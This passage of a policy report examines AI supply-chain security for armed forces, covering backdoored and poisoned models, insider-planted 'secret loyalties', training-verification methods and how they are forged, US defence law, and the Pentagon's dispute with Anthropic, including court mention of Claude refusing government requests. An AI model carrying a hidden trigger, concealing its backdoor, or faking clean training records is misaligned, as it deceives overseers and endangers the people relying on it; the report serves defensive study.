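Now suppose the model the ministry downloaded has a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted in their agents, which activates when the agent encounters a file path from a certain organisation. The model's maker may have planted the backdoor deliberately or introduced it by unknowingly training on poisoned web pages. The table compares this model with one that was released without a backdoor but whose weights a stranger then altered on the hub.

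| Check | Weights altered on the hub | Backdoor from the maker's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only format | Passes | Passes |
| Hash from the maker's website | Fails | Passes |
| Maker's signature | Fails | Passes |
| Ordinary performance tests before approval | May pass | Probably passes |
| List of components | Fails if it includes a hash of the weights | Passes |

In the right-hand column, every record can be accurate. The ministry has the file that the maker published, the maker signed it, and the list correctly names a web crawl as the source of the data. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre nevertheless recommend lists of components and blocking known triggers as remedies for backdoors. A list could help an investigator trace a known backdoor, but it would not reveal an unknown one, and a buyer cannot block a trigger without knowing it.

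Signatures have the same limit in ordinary software. Early in 2026, attackers got into the system that builds LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, and published a release that stole passwords. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised build system can give malicious software a valid signature, because the legitimate system did produce it. An outsider can often detect such a change in ordinary software by rebuilding the program from its source and comparing the results. Training a model again gives slightly different weights each time, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

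They suggest narrowing this gap by separating out the steps that can be repeated exactly. Preparing data, converting a model to another format and compressing it usually give the same output from the same input. A ministry that wants a compressed model could therefore download the developer's signed original and compress it itself, or repeat a supplier's conversion and compare the hashes. That would cover many of the GGUF files on public hubs, since third parties often make these from other developers' models. Only the training would then depend on other evidence, such as attestation.

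A model's origins are also hard to record because it may descend from several other models, while the software tools that record origins are designed for products built from one set of source files by a fixed process. Developers merge the weights of different models, train a small model on the answers of a large one, and attach adapters that somebody else trained. A merged model can inherit faults from each of its parents, and a compressed copy often has the same name as the original although its weights differ.

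Cesarano and Monperrus use LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images, to show why missing records of a model's origins matter. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. No software tracked which models were derived from the collection, so nobody could list them all. The same problem would arise with a poisoned data set or a backdoored base model. A military buyer could require a signed record of every parent model and data set, but many developers have commercial or legal reasons to keep these secret. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore propose records that confirm certain facts without revealing the details, and they expect regulators or customers would have to demand them.

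### What eight governments recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US cover most of these measures in joint guidance, first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. Organisations are supposed to choose measures based on their own risks. The guidance includes no tests of how well the measures work, so the last column of the table draws on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

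| Part of the supply chain | Main measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Trusted sources, quarantine and testing, cleaning, hashes and signatures, comparing models trained on different data | Hashes reliably reveal later changes. Filters have mixed results. Voting among models has a mathematical guarantee but can cost much accuracy. |
| Models | Weights-only formats, trusted makers, a registry, performance tests, monitoring, adversarial training, pruning and fine-tuning | Weights-only formats prevent code in weight files by design. Performance tests often miss backdoors. Repairs have mixed results. |
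| Software | Hashes and signatures, malware scans, lists of components, few access rights, prompt updates | Mostly general good practice. Attackers have evaded scanners. |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Signed drivers and firmware, checks at start-up, logging, separate networks for administrators | General good practice |
| Outside services | Security reviews, monitoring, audit rights and other contract terms | General good practice |

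General good practice can still be worth following. For example, restricting an AI system's access rights limits the damage from a malicious file, a poisoned model or an honest mistake. This doesn't need to be shown by experiments with language models, because a program can't delete files it has no permission to change.

Some of the advice on models is more doubtful. The guidance says that adversarial training strengthens a model's resistance to poisoned data, but in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments it sometimes taught a model to hide its backdoor better. The guidance also recommends reproducible builds, in which users assemble a model from its components and compare hashes. This works for packaging and conversion but not for training. The guidance correctly notes that hashes and signatures do not reveal changes made before publication.

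## Can a developer show that nobody tampered with training?

An attacker who wants to get past hashes and signatures has good reason to tamper with the model before the developer publishes it, while the weights are still changing. The developer can try to keep attackers away from the training run and can collect evidence to convince outsiders that nobody tampered with it. Keeping attackers out is mostly ordinary security work, but the methods for producing the evidence are still experimental.

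### Secret loyalties

Unlike someone who poisons web pages, an employee or an intruder with an employee's password can write directly to the training data, watch the results and try again. Banerjee and Aarne think such access could eventually let someone give a model a "sophisticated secret loyalty", which they consider worse than a backdoor. Such a model would pursue someone's goals across many situations, without waiting for a trigger, and would adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery.

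The attacker might use the same kind of poisoned data as for a simple backdoor, but the model has to be capable enough to plan on the attacker's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable of this when they wrote, but might be soon. They also doubted that outsiders could create such a loyalty by poisoning web text, because it may take more precise changes than scattered pages can produce. The threat therefore comes mainly from people with inside access.

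Executives are a special case because they can give a business reason for unusual access and can influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne mention Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as companies where concentrated power went unchecked. Volkswagen is the closest parallel because software in its cars detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them.

### Two people for every change

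Most of the measures that Banerjee and Aarne propose limit what one person can do alone. Only staff who need to change the training data, filters or checkpoints should be able to do so, and a second person should have to approve each change to a data set or filter. Releasing a model should take several people's approval, and someone independent should check that the released weights match the approved checkpoint. A bribed engineer would then need an accomplice, but a chief executive might order two people to approve a change. The approval rule therefore works against executives only if they have no power over the approvers or the software that enforces it.

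Logs help investigators find out who changed what. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so anyone who rewrites an old entry has to rewrite all the later ones too. Storing copies on write-once drives makes rewriting the log harder still. A developer can also plant known malicious examples in incoming data from time to time. If the filters stop catching them, somebody may have replaced or weakened the filters.

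Banerjee and Aarne recommend stronger insider-threat programmes but don't describe them in detail. Such programmes usually combine background checks with monitoring for unusual behaviour. The monitoring matters because an employee who passes a background check may develop a grievance or accept a bribe years later.

These controls slow down work, which Banerjee and Aarne see as one reason companies don't adopt them. Some also have security drawbacks. If each team knows only part of the filtering system, no ordinary insider can learn how to evade all of it, but the filters may get worse, and the few people who know the whole system gain power. Nobody has measured how much these controls protect a developer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government teams measure this by attacking willing companies, as a US National Security Agency team did with military networks in a 1997 exercise. That team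 exposed serious weaknesses using only publicly available tools.

### Theft and alteration

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the think tank RAND, sets out security levels for protecting models against theft. Banerjee and Aarne want to extend the top three levels to cover tampering. They describe the attackers a developer would have to withstand at each level as follows.

| RAND level | Attackers | People | Budget |
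|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, over several years | Up to about $1 billion |

A company could start on defences for level 3 now, but Banerjee and Aarne say that those for levels 4 and 5 need more research. A military supplier should probably expect attackers of at least level 4.

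Many measures against theft also make tampering harder, because thieves and saboteurs both have to get in. Examples are giving fewer people access, keeping fewer copies of the weights and isolating the training network. Measures that control what leaves the network help only against theft. At two bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes, so a limit on outgoing data can make stealing it slow and conspicuous. A saboteur doesn't need to take anything out and may need to bring in very little. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor would fit into about two megabytes. Encrypting stored weights doesn't stop someone from changing the training data either. Developers therefore need to guard their data, filters and training code as closely as their weights, and to control who can change them as well as who can read them.

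### Models that build their successors

Approval by two people protects less if neither of them wrote the change or fully understands it. According to Infobae, Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Banerjee and Aarne had set their fictional scenario of a poisoned coding agent in late 2028, with AI writing about 95% of new code at leading technology companies.

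A model that writes training code, filters or synthetic data is part of the next model's supply chain. If it has a backdoor, it could weaken a filter or add poisoned examples long after the attacker has lost access. Draganov and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through answers that look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to record which model wrote each synthetic example, and developers could do the same for code. They also suggest that government employees have models from several companies check one another's work. Developers could review code the same way. Models from different companies are less likely to share a backdoor, though they may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

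### Proof-of-learning

None of these measures gives an outsider much reason to believe a developer. An outsider could ask to repeat the training, but the result would not match exactly, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier twice with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The two final sets of weights were about 96% as far apart as those of two unrelated models. When the researchers repeated only one step from a saved checkpoint, the difference was about 0.1%.

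They therefore proposed checking training in short segments. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, and records the settings and the data used in between. A verifier loads the checkpoint from step t, W_t, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result, W′_{t+k}, with the developer's next checkpoint. The segment passes if

‖W′_{t+k} − W_{t+k}‖ < δ.

The tolerance δ must be larger than the rounding differences that occur in honest training but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Their largest network, ResNet-50, has about 23 million weights.

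Other researchers soon found ways to forge such records. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed inventing a series of checkpoints and altering training examples until they seemed to lead from each checkpoint to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues could not get one version of this attack to work and found that saving checkpoints more often blocks another, but they discovered a simpler forgery. The attacker draws a straight line from random starting weights to the finished model, places invented checkpoints along it, spaced far less than δ apart, and reports a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights hardly move, so the result is within δ of the next checkpoint.

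This forgery passed even when the verifier repeated every step, and it required almost no computation. A dishonest supplier could use it to fake a clean training record for a backdoored model. Fang and colleagues stopped all the attacks known at the time by making the tolerance depend on the size of each update, but they could not prove that the new rule would stop future attacks.

### Checking which data a model saw

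Proof-of-learning was meant to ensure that forging a proof took at least as much computation as training. That would not deter a state, which could carry out a second training run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore looked for checks that would also work against an attacker with plenty of computing power.

They require the developer to calculate the random seed for training from a hash of the data set. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character in the data changes both. This keeps an attacker from making up data afterwards to fit a finished model. It should also obstruct the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a network's random numbers, because the trainer could no longer choose those numbers.

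Another check relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just read. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d.

A higher M means the model predicts the document better than text it has not seen. M usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, so a verifier can test whether the developer used the stated data at the stated time. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues tested this method on their own models with 124 million weights and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights.

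A verifier can run the memory test only on documents it knows about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one training segment, the test did not detect it. The weights did change by an unusual amount, and repeating the segment confirmed the tampering, but the secret data made up at least 5% of the segment. They acknowledge that the method misses small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It can therefore expose a developer that lies about a large part of its data, but not an insider who secretly adds a few hundred documents.

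### How much of a run to repeat

Suppose that a verifier divides a training run into 1,000 segments and repeats 20 of them, chosen at random after the developer has handed over its records. If somebody tampered with one segment, the chance that it is among the 20 is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. If somebody tampered with 100 segments, the chance of missing all of them is

(900 ÷ 1,000) × (899 ÷ 999) × … × (881 ÷ 981) ≈ 0.12,

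so the verifier finds the tampering about 88% of the time. This assumes that a repeated segment always reveals tampering, which a loose tolerance may prevent.

Repeating 20 segments takes about 2% of the computing used for the original training. For the larger Olmo 3 model, whose pretraining took about 47 days, that would be roughly one day on the same machines. If only one segment were bad, the verifier would have to repeat 950 segments to have a 95% chance of finding it, which would take almost 45 days.

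An attacker who expects such checks will try to tamper with as few segments as possible. This can weaken the attack, because Souly and colleagues found that poison works less well when much of it falls into the same batch. Backdoors also fade under clean training, so an attacker would probably choose a segment near the end. A verifier could therefore repeat more of the late segments. However, developers often finish post-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own examples during training. The checks by Choi and colleagues don't cover this stage, because they require the developer to fix the data in advance.

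The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat the training, and access to the training data, code and weights, which most companies keep secret. Choi and colleagues suggest using a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to outside networks.

### Making training repeatable

If training gave exactly the same result each time, the verifier could reject any discrepancy, and a forger could not pass off tampering as normal variation. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this across three types of Nvidia processor. They calculated with more digits than they needed and rounded after each operation, which usually removes the small differences between processors.

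Rounding alone fails when two processors get results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to 2 and 3. The developer records which way it rounded in such close cases, and the auditor copies those choices. With this method, the researchers exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50 and of a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights.

A customer who suspects foul play can then ask an auditor to repeat the whole run. The developer and the auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, with a single hash at the top that represents them all. If the top hashes differ, they work down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is right. The main cost is the auditor's complete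 second run, which few customers could afford for a large model.

### Larger models

Two projects from 2026 reduced the resources needed for verification and tried larger models. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is meant for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. Its verifiers compare gradients, the adjustments that the training program calculates from the data, because tampering shows up more clearly in gradients than in weights. The team first measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on ten types of processor, then rejected anything well outside that range.

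In a test of this system on the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, an attacker who knew the rules tried to change 100 predictions about which the model was nearly undecided. Without checks, 86 attempts succeeded, and none did when the attacker had to stay within the permitted range. A proof-of-learning-style check on weights let all 100 succeed when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. With five verifiers and 5% of the run checked, the system added 14.3% to the computation.

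The cost figure comes from training only about 25 million of the model's weights. The method doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program keeps alongside the weights. It also relies partly on a deposit that a company loses if it is caught cheating, which may deter a company that wants to save money but not a hostile state.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a program that runs on the developer's own machines during training. It records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, and repeats a random 1% of steps. They tested it on models with up to 2.02 billion weights, training all of the weights. For the largest model, training with the program took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory, measured over 100 million tokens.

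If an insider hid 250 undeclared documents in 250 different steps, the chance of repeating at least one of those steps would be 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If the insider instead put ten documents in each of 25 steps, the chance would be only 22%. The system also works only if the developer cannot forge or alter the recording program. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make this difficult, but call its security an engineering assumption. The developer controls the machine that runs the program, and a developer with a state's help might well be able to reverse-engineer the code.

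### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust such a program. The developer can prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and combine the results into one certificate for the whole run. This is easiest for fine-tuning with an adapter, because most of the weights stay fixed. Other systems can prove to a buyer that a developer trained with differential privacy.

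The obstacle is the time needed to generate a proof. In an example from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a proof for one batch of 128 handwritten digits took 16.7 seconds, 11 times as long as the calculation itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a larger but still small image network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

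Liang and colleagues therefore prove something easier, which is how well a model does on a test. The developer commits to a set of weights, an auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer proves the score. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights. This method stops a developer from swapping in a better model for the test or inventing a score, but a backdoored model will still pass with a valid proof if the questions don't contain its trigger.

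| Method | Largest model tested | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | 23 million weights | Storing checkpoints, repeating some steps | Cheap forgeries pass the original check |
| Memory tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion | 1.3% more computing | Miss small additions |
| Exact repetition (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | A second full run | Too expensive for large models |
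| Gradient checks (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion, of which 25 million trained in the cost test | 14.3% more computing | Leave out the optimizer state |
| Recording during training (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | Relies on a program that the developer must not be able to forge |

Even the larger Olmo 3 model has 16 times as many weights as the largest one that Liu and Sharma tested.

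Secure hardware can also provide evidence about every step. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot normally read or change. The chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program also hashes its training data and the finished weights, the signed statement can link all three. A buyer can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, without repeating any training.

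Srivastava and colleagues say that training runs slower in this mode. They also warn that customers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in protected hardware can still be attacked through the processor's design or the host machine. The buyer also has to trust the chipmaker. Armed forces that already depend on the same chipmaker for their own computers may find this easier to accept than trusting every model developer.

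### Honest training on poisoned data

Even if all these problems were solved, proof that a developer ran the stated program on the stated data without interference would not reveal poison already in the data. A valid signature has the same limitation. A verifier who repeated all 1,000 segments would find that every one matched, because the developer trained the model exactly as stated. The certificate that Liu and Sharma propose would show that a developer used no undeclared data, but not that the declared data are clean.

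An insider who knows that the company proves how it trained its model can put the poison in the declared data, using harmless-looking examples like those of Draganov and colleagues. An executive could have such a data set approved, signed and logged like any other, and the resulting proof would still be valid.

A proof does commit the developer to a specific set of training data, so it can't change its account later. Liu and Sharma's certificate lets a verifier check whether a particular text was in that data. If investigators later expose a network of poisoned websites, a buyer could find out whether the model was trained on pages from those sites, even if the developer didn't want to disclose it.

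## What do armed forces demand of the AI models they buy?

Evidence about how a model was trained is expensive to produce, and developers have little reason to share it unless a customer insists. Armed forces are well placed to insist because they spend a great deal, test what they buy and can exclude suppliers they distrust. But so far, the US military has been much more specific about the freedom it wants in using a model than about how developers should make one.

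### What is different about a military buyer

The absence of known incidents is less reassuring to an army than to a bank, because an army has to expect attacks by capable states. A criminal with a backdoor in a bank's model has to use it to make money, and every use leaves evidence for investigators, whereas a state can leave its backdoor unused until the first day of a war.

One use of a backdoor can also do damage in many places at once. The largest agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned ran the attacker's command in about half of the trials that included a file path from the target organisation. If 40 headquarters each used a copy of that agent, and every copy was given such a path once on the same morning, about 20 copies would run the command. A spare copy of the same model offers little protection, because it has the same fault.

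An attacker who waits also risks the army replacing the model before the backdoor becomes useful. Classified networks reduce this risk because they slow updates. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), engineers can't patch Anthropic's Claude models the way they patch ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon then test before approving it for operations. The delay gives testers time to find problems, but it also keeps a compromised model in service longer. When the Pentagon declared Claude a security risk in March 2026, it allowed up to 180 days for removal, and in September it was still preparing to move classified work to other models.

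The same court order gives an unusually detailed public account of how the Pentagon checks models. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company for top secret work. Testers give each new model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The tests should reveal whether a model performs badly or refuses legitimate work, but they probably would not reveal a backdoor.

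### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff who use commercial models can do so through GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, until its dispute with Anthropic. More than 1.7 million people had used the platform by the end of August, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

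The work is mostly administrative. ExecutiveGov mentions planning, market research, reconciling supply updates and drafting transport requirements. A model that subtly distorted supply figures during a crisis could still do serious harm.

All three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. This rating covers the cloud environment, so it is evidence that outsiders would have trouble reading the data or reaching the servers, but not that the weights are free of backdoors.

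### Section 1513

Congress has told the Pentagon to look further up the supply chain. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. Enacted on 18 December 2025, it orders the secretary of defense to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI and to make contractors follow it.

The section applies to any AI or machine-learning system that the department acquires and to its components, including the source code, weights, training data, details of the training methods, and the software that developers use to check whether the system is trustworthy. The framework must address counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft, as well as staff training, monitoring and incident reporting. Its strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which should get protection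 similar to that of the government's intelligence and military command networks.

The secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for the department's contracts, or take similar action to require contractors to adopt the framework's practices. As far as possible, the framework should extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data. That saves effort, but CMMC exists mainly to keep information from leaking, so an AI version would need additional controls against tampering.

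The wording leaves two gaps, the first of which concerns open-weight models. The requirements apply to companies that have an agreement with the department and that develop, deploy, store or host the AI. Scale AI was this kind of contractor when it fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 for military use, but Meta would not be covered just for having developed the original model. The law counts the original training data as part of the system, but a contractor cannot protect data it never had access to.

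The other gap is that the passage on insider threats mentions only the department's own workforce, while the people best able to subvert a model work for its developer. The department could still cover the developer's staff under the clauses on tampering and supply chains, and it would be sensible to do so.

The secretary must also weigh the benefits of the rules against the harm of slowing down AI development, which will limit what the department can demand. A requirement to use file formats that hold only weights would easily pass this test, but a requirement to repeat part of a training run might not.

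### Deadlines and the next act

The only fixed date in section 1513 is for a progress report to Congress, due within 180 days. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) calculates this as 16 June 2026 and notes that the framework and the contract rules have no deadline. CMMC is a discouraging precedent, because it began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and the department finished it only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, contract rules for AI would arrive in about 2031. A companion provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, covers the department's own AI security policy and required a report on threats and defences by 31 August 2026. The department does not appear to have published the section 1513 framework or a draft contract rule by early December.

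The act for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished in mid-November. The House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, that version would create a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development and purchase through to use. The programme would help to show how often backdoored models reach military buyers, which nobody knows. It would be less useful against a backdoor that an enemy saves for a war, since the first report might come too late.

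Congress also wants the department to adopt AI faster. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the bill that left the House committee in June included a framework to speed up security approval and deployment of models on the department's platforms. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's version calls for a department-wide system for using AI agents. Faster approval would remove compromised models sooner but leave testers less time with each new one. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain, mainly because of disagreements over spending and Iran.

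### Bans by country of origin

The 2026 act also bans some developers by name. Section 1532 requires the department to exclude from its systems AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The section also restricts contractors' use of such AI in their work for the department.

A ban is easy to apply to an app or a cloud service but harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune and sell under a new name. Cesarano and Monperrus found that no software reliably tracks which models descend from which others. A buyer with access to the weights could compare them with those of banned models, because a fine-tuned copy is usually much closer to its original than an unrelated model is. That comparison would miss a model trained from scratch on a banned model's answers, even though those answers may have passed on a hidden preference to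 it.

A ban protects against a foreign supplier that plants a backdoor and sells the model openly, but not against a foreign state that publishes poisoned web pages for American developers to collect, or that recruits one of those developers' employees.

### NATO and the UK

NATO relies more on principles. Its 2021 AI strategy committed members to six, including traceability and reliability. Under the reliability principle, members should clearly define how each AI application will be used and test its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life. When NATO revised the strategy in 2024, it called for shared testing facilities across the alliance. Britain's Ministry of Defence went into more detail in JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, which requires each defence organisation to make a senior officer responsible for the subject.

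Requiring a model to have defined uses is sensible, because testers can cover a much larger share of the situations it might meet in one narrow job than in general office work. But these documents mainly guide governments and their staff, and they apply to a commercial developer only if officials put equivalent terms into a contract. Section 1513 has a clearer route into contracts, but it has not yet produced any rules a contractor could follow.

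### Which attacks would the rules stop?

The table compares the American rules with the evidence on each kind of attack, assuming that the department eventually carries out section 1513 in full.

| Threat | Most relevant rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder changes a contractor's weights or data | Section 1513 | Good, if the standards cover tampering as well as theft |
| Malicious code in a model's files | Section 1513 and ordinary software security | Good, because safe formats and scans already exist |
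| Poisoned web pages | Section 1513's clause on data poisoning | Small, because no filter reliably finds well-disguised poison |
| Backdoor planted by a banned foreign developer | Section 1532 | Good for direct purchases, weaker for models derived from banned ones |
| Backdoor planted by an approved supplier or its staff | Clearances and tests before use | Weak, because tests rarely contain the trigger |
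| Supplier changes its terms or withdraws | Contract terms | Gives the department a legal claim but not a working model |

The rules are strongest against threats that ordinary computer security already handles. A contract can require developers to try harder to prevent web poisoning, but nobody has invented a filter that stops it. The department could instead require measures that developers can take today, such as keeping an exact copy of the training data and reviewing documents that name military networks.

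Better testing could help with some of the remaining problems. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks the AI in battlefield systems under realistic conditions. The team's methods include data poisoning, physical patches that deceive a vehicle's or drone's image recognition, and stealing models. Most research on such attacks has taken place in laboratories, where lighting, distance and the attacker's knowledge may be more favourable to the attack than in the field.

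A team like this can find exploitable faults that nobody planted, but it is less likely to find a deliberate backdoor with an unusual trigger. It could plant its own backdoor to test whether the operators notice when the model misbehaves and whether the rest of the system limits the damage. This test would be useful even if nobody ever learns to detect every backdoor.

### The Anthropic designation

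The Pentagon has used supply-chain law against Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, including special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on those two uses, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

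On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, the department would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

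Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, that Claude might get worse as the company introduced new data, and that the department would depend on a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the incident with media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the incident was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive had told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

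Anthropic replied that once the department has deployed a model, Anthropic has no access to it and can't see the department's prompts, change the weights or shut the model down. It added that a deployed model does not change on its own. The government offered no evidence against this. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

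The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and the two courts reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What creates a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
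| Ruling | For Anthropic | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Designation | Set aside | In force |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the law at issue concerns covert acts, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. It also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The judge noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

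In Washington, the majority saw a risk in Anthropic's acknowledged practice of training Claude not to perform certain tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but ruled that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It gave little weight to the fact that deployed models don't change, because the department can't use models "trapped in amber" and will need new versions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved these problems.

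Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside sabotage, should mean deliberate deception. Bot Mutiny reports her warning that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk a designation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law therefore remained in force at the start of December, and its future was undecided.

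Contractors have to find out where they use Anthropic's technology, directly or indirectly, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out. An accurate AI bill of materials would make this much quicker.

Michael was right that tests can't rule out a backdoor in an update, as the experiments with poisoned models have shown, but this is true of every supplier. The California judge wrote that the government had conceded this. If the department replaces Claude with another company's model, it still has to trust a developer whose training it can't check. Neither the memo nor the later declarations contained technical evidence that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to plant a backdoor.

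The government's case is stronger on changes that a supplier makes openly. A developer decides how each new version behaves, and a customer that needs the latest model has limited power to object. Testing is much more useful here, because anyone who asks the model to do the task will see it refuse. The department could keep the old version until the new one passes, negotiate the right to keep using the old one for a fixed period, and prepare a second supplier in advance. These measures would also help if a supplier went bankrupt or another company bought it. They would give the department time to switch, though the old model would fall further behind newer ones the longer the switch took.

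## Would models built only for military use be safer?

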